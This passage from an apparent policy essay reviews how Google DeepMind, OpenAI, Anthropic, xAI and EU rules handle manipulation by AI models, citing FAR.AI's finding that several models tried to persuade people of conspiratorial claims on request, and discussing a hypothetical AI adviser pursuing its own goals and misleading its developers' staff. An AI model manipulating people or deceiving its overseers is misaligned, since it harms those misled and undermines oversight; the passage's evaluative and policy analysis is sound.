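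The framework's other weakness is that Google judges its own compliance. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement but criticises its thin section on governance, its reliance on internal judgement and its limited accountability to outsiders.

Manipulation has nevertheless become a regular part of Google's testing. The work by Akbulut and colleagues, described earlier, explains the methods behind Google's published manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro, and the October report on Gemini 4 Argon has about 15 pages on the subject. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also reports tests for manipulation. Experiments like those on Gemini 3 Pro are useful evidence for an inability argument. But because the researchers supply the goal, the results don't show whether the model would pursue a goal of its own when advising its developers.

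A formal threshold doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse when a user asks it to manipulate people. In August 2025, the research organisation FAR.AI found that several leading models almost always tried to persuade people of controversial or conspiratorial claims when asked to. Its follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved while Google's had become worse.

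OpenAI moved in the opposite direction from Google on formal thresholds. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Google's document. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Anthropic also left persuasion out of the commitments in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, saying the capability was not yet well enough understood. Restrictions on customers may work against propagandists, but they do little to stop a model from misleading the company's own staff.

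European rules cover manipulation more explicitly. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. Another of the four is loss of control, which is closer to the case of an adviser pursuing its own aims. The AI Act bans certain manipulative practices, such as subliminal techniques, when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

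Akbulut and colleagues point out that both the Act and the code define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. They argue that tests before release also have to examine how a model tries to influence people, since testers can observe these attempts before any harm occurs. Such tests are especially important for a restricted adviser because, if harm did occur, a one-word answer would give investigators very little evidence of how the adviser had influenced the decision.
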